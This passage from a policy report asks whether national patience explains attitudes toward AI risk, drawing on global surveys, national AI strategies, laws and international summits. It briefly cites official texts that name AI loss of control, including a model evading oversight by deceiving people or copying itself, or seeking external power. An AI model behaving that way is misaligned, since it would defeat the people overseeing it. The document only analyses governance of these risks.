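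Surveys of all adults do not support the hypothesis either. In 2026, Pew found the most concern about AI in Australia, the United States and Canada, which are patient, and Brazil, which is impatient. For the World Risk Poll in 2019, Gallup asked people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm their country over the next 20 years. In North America, 47 per cent of people answered "mostly harm", as did 49 per cent in Latin America, although these regions are at opposite ends of the patience ranking. In East Asia, 11 per cent gave that answer.

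A better test may soon be possible. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in its 2026 World Poll. The Global Preferences Survey was part of the 2012 World Poll, so researchers should be able to compare patience with attitudes to AI in most of that survey's 76 countries. They would still need to account for income, because doing so considerably weakened the link between patience and climate policy.

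### Income, expected gains, trust and exposure

Income, rather than patience, could explain why concern about AI varies across countries. Pew found concern especially widespread in high-income countries, and *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports the same pattern for expected job losses. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes high levels of worry in Western countries in Gallup's data. Since rich countries also tend to be patient, these surveys could show a correlation between patience and concern even if patience had no effect.

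GlobeScan's results do not fit the income explanation. Young people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya were among the most likely to call AI's dangers very serious, while those in Italy, Japan and the Netherlands were among the least likely. This may be because the balance between hope and fear varies with income but the perceived size of the danger does not.

Expected economic gains probably affect attitudes toward AI. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, the countries where people were most excited about AI tended to be those where they most expected it to help the economy, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. This finding is partly circular, because someone who likes AI will probably give a hopeful answer to both questions. Still, it suggests a simple explanation for why hopes are high in East and Southeast Asia and worry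 is low in several countries there. People in the region may expect more near-term benefit from AI, regardless of how patient they are.

Trust in government follows a similar pattern. In the Ipsos survey, 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country surveyed. The average was 54 per cent, and the figure was 76 per cent in Indonesia and 81 per cent in Singapore. Pew also found that people enthusiastic about AI are more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. Trust may calm people's worries, or people who already like AI may see less need for a strict regulator. In either case, people who worry about AI because they distrust their government may be no more patient than people who trust theirs.

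Opinions on foreign regulators matter for a global agreement. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The median shares who did were 53 per cent for the European Union, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Respondents therefore trusted the two countries that lead in AI less than the European Union, which has no comparable AI industry.

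Experience with AI does not consistently make people more enthusiastic about it. Google reports from its own survey that the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 29 to 40 per cent in a year, but only 33 per cent were more excited than concerned. Use rose by 14 points in India and 23 points in Mexico, where 69 per cent were excited.

The amount people hear about AI also does little to explain differences in concern between countries. Pew's 2025 figures, reported by Tangermann in Futurism, show that about half of people in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya. In 2026, more than half of people in Japan and Sweden had heard a lot, as had 48 per cent in the United States. Yet in GlobeScan's survey, young Americans were more than three times as likely as young Japanese to call the dangers very serious. The content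 of news coverage may matter more than the amount people see, but these surveys did not measure content.

Of these explanations, expected gains and trust best fit the differences between Asia and the West. Neither is a form of patience, and both could change within a few years if AI caused mass unemployment or a government handled an accident badly.

### Answering styles, online panels and censorship

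In some cultures people are more inclined to agree with whatever an interviewer asks. Suppose that a share a of respondents agree with every statement, and that a share w of the others really are nervous about AI. The survey then records

a + (1 − a)w

If w is 40 per cent in two countries, but a is zero in one and 30 per cent in the other, the recorded figures are 40 and 58 per cent. People in the second country appear much more worried than people in the first, although both are equally worried.

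This habit would also raise agreement with hopeful statements, so if it caused most of the variation, countries that report a lot of excitement would also report a lot of nervousness. Stanford HAI finds that the two do not correspond closely. China and Indonesia report the most excitement, with nervousness below 50 per cent, while people in North America and Europe generally report less excitement and more nervousness. The rise in India's nervousness is also hard to explain this way, because excitement there rose by only two points.

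Answering styles may affect GlobeScan's figures more than Public First's. Someone who calls every problem on a list very serious will also call AI very serious. Public First avoids this problem by asking people to rank AI against their other concerns.

Online surveys in poorer countries miss people without good internet access. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online, and their Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated. More than 80 per cent of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said that they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. But data on whole populations show more use of AI in richer countries. The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries remained when they controlled for age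 and education, but the villagers whom an online panel misses may differ in other ways.

In China, 13 per cent of young people called AI's dangers very serious. Censorship may have lowered this figure, since the state influences what people read about AI and some respondents may avoid criticising a technology that the government promotes. But the figure for Japan, which has a free press, was 12 per cent, so low worry in China may well be genuine.

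### Studies that include national culture

Direct studies of culture and attitudes to AI have mostly left out future orientation. The largest, *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez et al., 2025), analysed 3.8 million tweets that 1.6 million users in 117 countries posted about ChatGPT in the two months after its launch in November 2022. Its statistical model included Hofstede's dimensions of individualism, uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with the unknown) and power distance (acceptance of unequal power), but not long-term orientation.

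Rauchfleisch and colleagues expected people in individualistic countries to join the Twitter discussion early and to be positive. People there did join early, but they were more negative. Positive tweets were less common in countries with high uncertainty avoidance. Programmers and mathematicians were more favourable than people who wrote for a living.

The study also found that the discussion grew more critical mainly because sceptical people joined it, while early users did not change their minds much. A similar process could affect opinion polls in countries where few people have heard much about AI yet. The results apply only to people who chose to tweet about ChatGPT, and China blocks Twitter.

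Cummings-Koether, Durner and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, used a questionnaire that covers long-term orientation, but they had only 21 participants from nine countries, far too few to compare nations. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Chi and colleagues, in which long-term orientation affected how strongly trust in service robots led people to accept them. Accepting service robots is very different from supporting limits on advanced AI.

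### Concern for future generations

Patience over money concerns a person's own future, but an AI catastrophe would also harm people not yet born. Longtermism is the view that protecting the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks today. Researchers have studied such beliefs much less than patience, particularly outside Western countries. In *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations*, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed the public in several countries and found that people generally wanted the law to protect future generations more than they thought it did.

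National differences in altruism, future-oriented values and willingness to pay for climate action all suggest that concern for future generations does not rise with patience. But none of them measures exactly that concern. The altruism questions, for example, were about giving to good causes today. The index of intergenerational solidarity that Syropoulos and colleagues used is no substitute, because it combines outcomes such as child mortality, forest loss and national saving, which depend heavily on wealth and policy. Still, the evidence gives no reason to assume that people in Brazil or India care less about their descendants than people in Sweden do.

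### From worry to sacrifice

People who worry about AI may still be unwilling to give up much to reduce the risk if they discount the future heavily. Suppose two people both see a 5 per cent chance of an AI disaster in three years and would each value the loss at 100,000 dollars. They are equally worried, with an expected loss of 5,000 dollars each. But if one discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and the other at 50 per cent, the first should pay up to about 4,300 dollars now to remove the danger and the second only about 1,500.

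Patience could affect how much people would sacrifice to reduce AI risk without affecting how much they worry about it. A poll that asked only about worry would miss this effect, so the lack of a correlation between national patience and worry is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it may seem. To test for the effect, pollsters would have to ask how much people would pay for safety, as Gallup did for global warming when it asked people about giving up 1 per cent of their income.

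Survey questions about regulation usually leave out its drawbacks. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 70 per cent of respondents thought that AI needed regulation. In the United States, 41 per cent said that federal regulation would not go far enough and 27 per cent that it would go too far, with most of the rest unsure. People may favour regulation because they expect companies to pay for it, and few may have considered that strict limits could delay a new medicine or slow their own wage growth.

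Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google between 22 September and 10 October 2025 and asked them to choose between two priorities for AI. Advancing science, medicine and other fields was chosen by 58 per cent, and protecting industries through regulation by 41 per cent. Support for the first option ranged from 46 to 71 per cent across countries.

The answers suggest that many people who are nervous about AI would not give up its benefits to protect existing industries. They might answer differently if giving up those benefits would prevent a catastrophe.

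## National AI strategies and laws: which risks and dates they name

Almost all governments promise economic growth in their national AI strategies, but few mention catastrophe. The governments that do mention it have populations with very different levels of patience. Official documents in China and India list loss of human control among the risks of AI. The 2025 American strategy does not, although Americans are among the most patient people in the Global Preferences Survey.

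### How to read a strategy as evidence

Researchers compare policy documents by coding them, which means asking the same questions of each one and recording the answers. For long-run AI risk, the useful questions are what dates a government sets for its goals, what benefits it promises, which risks it mentions, how much money it sets aside for safety, and what it legally requires developers to do. Recording misuse, loss of control and extinction separately is useful because a government may prepare for terrorists who use AI to make a weapon without considering that AI itself could escape control.

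Laws and budgets are better evidence of a government's priorities than its statements, because they require it to give something up. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all governments take long-run risk seriously, and that 80 per cent of those mention loss of control, compared with 50 per cent of the rest. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the serious governments impose binding duties, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. There would then be a 62 per cent chance that a government that mentions loss of control is serious, and a 91 per cent chance that one that imposes binding duties is.

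*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI and sovereignty, treats AI strategies as evidence of what institutions hope to do, and cautions that other evidence is needed to show whether they did it. Bareis and Katzenbach, whom the review cites, argue that strategies are partly performances, because describing a future can help bring it about. A government that wants to attract investors may therefore leave catastrophic risks out of its strategy even if its officials worry about them.

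A country's classification also depends on which document is used. *How countries write their AI futures* sorts strategies into four types and puts the American plan of 2025 in the growth-oriented group. The United States would have been in a different group if the paper had used a shorter set of legislative recommendations from March 2026.

### What published comparisons have found

The largest recent comparison is by Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They searched 205 countries and territories for AI strategies, found 95 that had one, and coded 74 national strategies that were public and available in English. They recorded whether each goal, method or principle on their list appeared in a strategy, and copied the passage that supported each decision.

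| What the strategy includes | Strategies out of 74 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 20% |

Differences in patience between countries cannot explain much about goals that nearly all of them share. If 71 of 74 strategies support research, patience could at most help explain why the other three do not. Governments differ more over commitments that constrain someone. Fewer than 30 strategies focus on laws and regulation, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. Faveri and Bhasin warn that ethical language without such commitments could damage public trust.

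Their results provide little information about long-run AI risk. None of the main categories they report concerns loss of control or extinction, and about two-thirds of the strategies date from 2022 or earlier, before most governments had paid much attention to chatbots. A single sentence on a risk also counts as much as a whole chapter. The low figure for national security may be misleading because some countries cover military AI in separate defence strategies.

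In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) looked more directly at safety. They coded strategies from 13 African countries and the African Union, and 35 speeches and official statements. They distinguished "proximate" risks, such as disinformation and biased algorithms, from "structural" ones, such as extreme concentration of power and AI that pursues goals of its own.

All 13 national strategies put a high emphasis on development. On safety, Iluobe and Selvan rated two countries high (Nigeria and Morocco), four medium to high, one medium and six low. Almost all of the attention to safety went to proximate risks. Leaders' statements did not always match their countries' strategies. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its leaders' statements scored low, and its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI".

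National culture does not explain the African ratings well. On Hofstede's 2010 scale of long-term orientation, Nigeria scores 13, Morocco 14, Zambia 30 and South Africa 34, yet Iluobe and Selvan rated Zambia's strategy low on safety and South Africa's medium. This is a weak test because all four scores are in the lower part of the scale, but the differences are the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

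Other comparisons leave out the time horizon. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) describes a study by Djeffal and colleagues that sorted AI policies in 22 countries and regions by how active the government is and whether it favours development or regulation. A government could regulate actively for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as privacy. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) coded 44 American and Chinese documents and rated how closely the two countries agreed on each topic. It discusses only topics with strong or moderate agreement, which helps in planning talks but would make the two countries look more alike than they are.

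### What current documents contain

The main American documents are the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) and an executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). China's economic plan for AI is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. A separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, covers risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it in detail.

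The table compares these four documents and the main laws or strategies of seven other governments and regional bodies on the same questions. The last column covers only duties on developers of the most advanced AI.

| Document | Latest target date | Main benefits promised | Most serious risks mentioned | Binding duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: AI Action Plan (2025) | None | Growth, science, military dominance | Weapons misuse, cyberattacks | None |
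| United States: June order (2026) | 60 days | Innovation, cyber defence | Cyberattacks | None |
| China: AI Plus (2025) | 2035 | Growth, science, public services | Opaque models, false output, bias | None |
| China: Framework 2.0 (2025) | None | Safe development of AI | Weapons misuse, loss of control | None |
| European Union: AI Act (2024) | None | A single market for trustworthy AI | Weapons misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control | Yes |
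| United Kingdom: strategy (2021) and action plan (2025) | 2031 | Growth, public services | AGI that does not share human aims | None |
| India: AI mission (2024) and guidelines (2025) | 2029 | Growth, access to computing | Misuse, loss of control | None |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act (2025) | None | Growth, research | Crime, data leaks, copyright violations | None |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act (in force 2026) | None | Competitiveness, quality of life | Unspecified safety risks | Yes |
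| Brazil: AI plan and Senate bill (both 2024) | 2028 | Public services, industry | Autonomous weapons, manipulation | Only in the bill |
| African Union: Continental AI Strategy (2024) | 2030 | Development, growth | Mainly near-term harms | None |

None of these laws or strategies makes human extinction a main concern. China's Framework 2.0 comes closest. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang (2025) quotes a passage on AI "self-replicating, developing self-awareness and seeking external power" and competing with humanity for control. In a commentary on the framework, cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing wrote of runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

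Framework 2.0 proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and a human control system at critical stages. It also proposes keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. The framework isn't binding, but Chinese authorities may turn parts of it into standards. Sheehan and Singer note that within four months of the first version's release, a standards body had drafted a plan to implement it. Ten days after the second version appeared, the same body invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

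Although China published an official English translation of the framework, Sheehan and Singer think its main audience was domestic, because regulators released it at the country's annual cybersecurity week instead of at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. They still conclude that China gives more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice. The country's binding AI rules have mostly served to control political content.

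The State Council's AI Plus plan supports that judgement. It covers farming, factories, schools, housing and care for the elderly, but has only one short section on security. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan also call for full implementation of AI Plus.

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to comply. METR (2025) wrote an example company safety policy based largely on that code, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and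 harmful manipulation.

European leaders have since become more worried about competitiveness. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal left the duties on the most powerful models in place.

South Korea's law resembles the European one but is much weaker. Its safety duties begin at 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars. A company with a turnover of 10 billion dollars could face a European fine of 300 million dollars, roughly 15,000 times the South Korean maximum. Under Japan's law, companies are expected to cooperate with the government, but there are no penalties.

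Budgets follow a similar pattern. The IndiaAI Mission has about 10,372 crore rupees (1.25 billion dollars), of which 20 crore, or 0.2 per cent, is for "safe and trusted AI". Brazil's plan for 2024 to 2028 gives 103 million of its 23 billion reais, about 0.4 per cent, to regulation and governance. Both categories include work on near-term problems such as bias, so the share for long-run AI risk must be smaller. The American Action Plan and China's AI Plus set no amount for safety. Britain is an exception, as it gave its AI Safety Institute an initial 100 million pounds in 2023.

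### Why a goal for 2035 does not imply patience

AI Plus has goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035, and China's 2017 plan already aimed for global leadership by 2030, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*. The American Action Plan sets no target years and describes its goals as being for "near-term execution". Target dates are poor evidence of discount rates, so this difference doesn't show that China's government is more patient.

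Suppose a government spends 1 billion dollars in 2025 on AI that will bring in 3 billion in 2035. The investment is worthwhile at any discount rate below 11.6 per cent a year, so either a very patient government or a moderately patient one could make it. If the 3 billion arrives in equal instalments over the ten years, the investment is worthwhile at rates of up to about 27 per cent, so even an impatient government might announce a goal for 2035.

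AI Plus resembles the case with instalments because its targets are staged. It aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, so most of the expected benefits would come well before 2035. The plan mentions "patient capital", but this means investors who will wait for AI companies to become profitable.

The lack of target years in the American plan isn't evidence of impatience either, since the White House also wants new chip factories, a stronger electricity grid and nuclear fusion power, all of which take years to produce benefits. Both governments plan for distant benefits, but the hypothesis is about whether they will give something up now to avoid a distant loss.

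Even a patient government may refuse to make sacrifices now to reduce a long-term AI risk if it doubts that the danger is real or that the remedy would work. We therefore can't judge a government's patience from its policies without knowing how likely its officials think the danger is, and national strategies rarely include probabilities.

### Do patient countries mention long-run risk more often?

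The next table compares the documents with both measures of national culture. South Korea's patience score is above zero, but its exact value is not in the sources for the other countries. Germany represents the European Union because the AI Act applies there.

| Country | Patience | Long-term orientation | Mentions loss of control | Binding duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.81 | 26 | No | No |
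| Germany | 0.62 | 83 | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 0.54 | 51 | Yes | No |
| China | 0.40 | 87 | Yes | No |
| Japan | 0.11 | 88 | No | No |
| India | −0.11 | 51 | Yes | No |
| Brazil | −0.26 | 44 | No | Bill only |
| South Korea | Above 0 | 100 | No | Yes |

Some pairs of countries fit the hypothesis. Germany is more patient than Brazil, and its law covers loss of control while the Brazilian documents do not. Britain and Japan fit as well. But India is much less patient than the United States, yet its government's 2025 guidelines list loss of control as a risk while the American plan does not.

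One way to measure the fit is to pair each country that mentions loss of control with each that does not, and count how often the first is more patient. Leaving out South Korea, the first is more patient in 7 of 12 pairs. With South Korea included, the first scores higher on long-term orientation in 8 of 16 pairs, the number expected by chance.

These counts depend heavily on which US administration's policy is coded. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered models that might evade human control. If the United States is coded from that order and every other entry stays the same, the more patient country is the one that mentions loss of control in 9 out of 10 pairs. For long-term orientation, the figure falls to 4 out of 15. A change of president is therefore enough to make weak evidence for the hypothesis look strong, even though Americans' patience was the same.

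The culture scores can also change. *What You Use is What You Get* (2024), a study of software teams, cites a newer long-term orientation score for Germany, 57 instead of 83. This does not affect the counts here, but it would matter in a study that used the scores themselves.

Binding duties are better evidence, but there are too few of them for a test. South Korea and Germany have such duties and high long-term orientation, but China and Japan also have high long-term orientation and no comparable duties. The European case is less clear than it appears in the table, because the same AI Act applies in Sweden, the most patient country in the survey, and in much less patient countries in southern and eastern Europe. Germany's government was also reluctant to accept strict duties. In November 2023, it joined France and Italy in proposing that developers of the most general models follow codes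 of conduct, with no penalties at first.

India's guidelines list loss of control as a risk, but they also include the principle of "innovation over restraint" and recommend against a new AI law for now. Mentioning a risk may therefore be weak evidence of a commitment to regulate it. If countries were compared by legal duties instead of mentions, India would no longer be a clear exception to the hypothesis, but neither the United States nor Britain would provide evidence for it.

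### The United States: patient people and a plan to win

The Action Plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence" that America must win, as it won the space race. The White House wants to remove regulations, build data centres faster and export American AI to allies. It also wants to limit China's access to advanced chips and influence in international bodies.

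The plan warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it asks government experts to test for these risks. It would also require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. This safety rule would be binding and enforced, but it would apply to biology laboratories and not to AI developers.

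The White House also admits in its plan that experts often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output. It proposes research on how to understand and control AI because, it says, unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. This research could also reduce the risk of losing control of AI, which the plan never mentions. Someone who coded only the risks named in the plan would miss this research.

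At least three explanations could reconcile this plan with Americans' high patience scores. The government may not share its citizens' patience. It may be patient but consider a catastrophe unlikely. Or it may believe that winning would bring lasting benefits, which a patient country should value highly. In the bargaining model discussed earlier, patience raised the value of a lasting victory about as much as the value of a lasting agreement, so it hardly affected the choice between them.

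The third possibility makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a patient country might either restrain AI to avoid a permanent loss or race to secure a permanent lead. Researchers can test it only if they say beforehand which policy they expect and what they assume the country believes about AI's dangers and about winning the race.

### When policy changes and culture does not

In October 2023, US President Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which led to the Action Plan.

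The two presidents' orders were less than fifteen months apart. Research on life expectancy suggests that Americans' patience changes by about 0.04 standard deviations in a decade, so it would have changed by about 0.005 standard deviations between the orders. Trump won the popular vote in 2024 by only 1.5 percentage points, so the change in voters' choices was also small compared with the change in policy.

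The second change came under the same president, in June 2026, when Trump ordered officials to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers of the most capable models may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a licensing system. Even so, the legal news service Mondaq calls it a notable departure for an administration that had consistently resisted measures it thought might slow innovation, and attributes the change to the arrival of more capable models.

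New evidence of danger probably explains this better than a change in patience. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate within the administration, with some officials worried that advanced models would make cyberattacks much faster. Officials expected these threats almost immediately, so even an impatient government had reason to act.

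Chinese policy changed for similar reasons. Regulators updated their safety framework after only a year because, according to its preface, AI had advanced "beyond expectation". They added a fuller discussion of weapons, freely downloadable models and loss of control. Both governments therefore paid more attention to dangerous capabilities as models improved, despite their different cultures and political systems.

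### Companies, rivals and institutions

Companies seem to have influenced the details of the June order. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The final order set the limit at 30 days. The law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, also found the order friendlier to industry than leaked drafts had suggested. Lobbying may not have caused the change, since some government officials wanted a lighter approach anyway.

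Rivalry is another plausible explanation. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that the United States treats technological leadership as essential to its security, while China's concerns include the stability of its regime and control over data. In December 2025, Trump again linked leadership in AI to American "dominance across many domains" in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The two leading countries have more to lose from a binding limit than others do, because it could let one catch up with or overtake the other.

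The table is consistent with this, since neither leader has binding national duties and the two governments that do are further behind. But Japan, Britain and India are also behind and have no such duties. A government that is behind may have less to lose from strict rules and still have no reason to adopt them.

Income may matter too. Iluobe and Selvan consider whether safety is a luxury that governments can afford only after meeting basic needs. They accept that shortages in health, education and infrastructure partly explain why African governments focus on development. But they doubt this is the whole explanation, because harms such as disinformation and surveillance are already present rather than distant, and because large technology companies also influence which problems governments treat as urgent.

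Their ratings support some of that doubt. Egypt is considerably richer per person than Ethiopia or Rwanda, but its strategy scored low on safety while theirs scored medium to high. Among richer countries, Japan and Germany have fairly similar incomes but very different laws. Countries' approaches to AI safety therefore don't simply follow income, though income might still affect how they treat long-run risk in particular, because poor countries have fewer specialists to study it.

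Political institutions affect how long a policy lasts. An American president can unilaterally cancel a predecessor's executive order, whereas changing the EU's AI Act requires agreement between the European Parliament and the member states. South Korea's legislature passed its AI law in December 2024, during a political crisis that ended in the president's removal, and the law took effect under his successor. Two equally patient countries could therefore have very different policies in ten years if one puts its safety rules in a law and the other in an executive order.

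Within the United States, California's approach to AI risk differs from the federal government's. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have imposed strict safety duties on AI developers, after strong opposition from much of the industry. He signed a narrower one a year later, when the state's population was much the same. The law requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to one million dollars per violation. The risks it covers include a model that evades its developer's control, which the federal Action Plan leaves out. Trump's December order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

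## International AI talks and agreements up to late 2026

Governments have signed many statements about AI since 2023, but none limits how capable an AI system may become. The first summit gave priority to catastrophic risk, and later ones to development and access. How patient a country is does not predict whether it signs. The United States signed under one president and refused under the next, and in September 2026 China's president asked for safeguards while the American president resisted them.

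### Four summits

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and focused it on the dangers of the most capable models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. The signatories recognised that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that it was difficult to keep in line with human intentions. Some governments already wanted a wider agenda. China's representative, Wu Zhaohui, said that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, argued in London that faulty and discriminatory decisions by AI, as well as threats to humanity, needed attention.

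South Korea, the main host of the May 2024 summit, put innovation and inclusion on the agenda alongside safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. One example they gave of such a risk was a model evading human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The Chinese government took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

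At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the French government shifted the focus towards investment and public benefit. About 60 countries and organisations signed a statement that put wider access to AI first and covered safety only briefly. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government said the statement did too little about national security.

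India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in a developing country. Its government pressed for access to computing power, models and training. A voluntary declaration with similar aims was endorsed by 88 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it imposed no duties.

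### A treaty, a United Nations panel and a Chinese plan

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it when it opened for signature in September 2024. Parties to the treaty must ensure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom in how they deal with private companies, as the American negotiators had wanted, and national security is exempt. The treaty mainly concerns harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, so a government can comply fully without addressing the risk of losing control of AI.

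In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI's opportunities and risks. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI, and neither can set binding rules. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

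In 2024, a United Nations advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, took part in none of the seven important AI governance initiatives it examined outside the UN. Poorer countries therefore had a particular reason to want a UN process, since each has one vote in the General Assembly.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan to win the AI race. The Chinese plan has thirteen points, most of them about infrastructure, data, open-source models and help for developing countries. The tenth covers safety, including proposals to grade risks and share information about threats. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

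The table compares the place of long-run AI risk in these documents.

| Document | First priority | Severe or long-run risk | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Safety of the most capable models | Catastrophic harm, problems of control | No |
| Seoul ministers' statement (2024) | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Severe risks, evasion of oversight | No |
| Council of Europe treaty (2024) | Human rights and democracy | Not a main concern | Yes |
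| Paris statement (2025) | Access to AI | Brief mention of safety | No |
| China's Action Plan (2025) | Development and infrastructure | Tenth of thirteen points | No |
| UN panel and dialogue (2025) | Shared evidence and wider participation | One topic among several | No |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Access and growth | Brief mention of safety | No |

The shift towards development took less than three years, which is too short for the patience of whole populations to have changed much. The later meetings included more countries, many of which had few AI companies and little computing power. The hosts also changed, and each host set the agenda for its meeting.

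### The United States and China before September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) notes that this principle has stood since.

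*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. In September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, for trade talks. Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade negotiations.

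### The September summit

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI's dangers on 23 September. Trump received Xi at the White House the next day. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted that morning that he wanted to leave the technology where it was. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) also describes Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting them.

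The two governments announced the results in nearly identical words but named the technology differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is the official American text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the Chinese text.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
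| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the technology in general "super intelligence". The White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to the new name, but the Chinese government continued to write "AI". The two countries had agreed to discuss the benefits and risks of AI in general, but someone who read only the American text might think the talks were specifically about machines far more capable than people.

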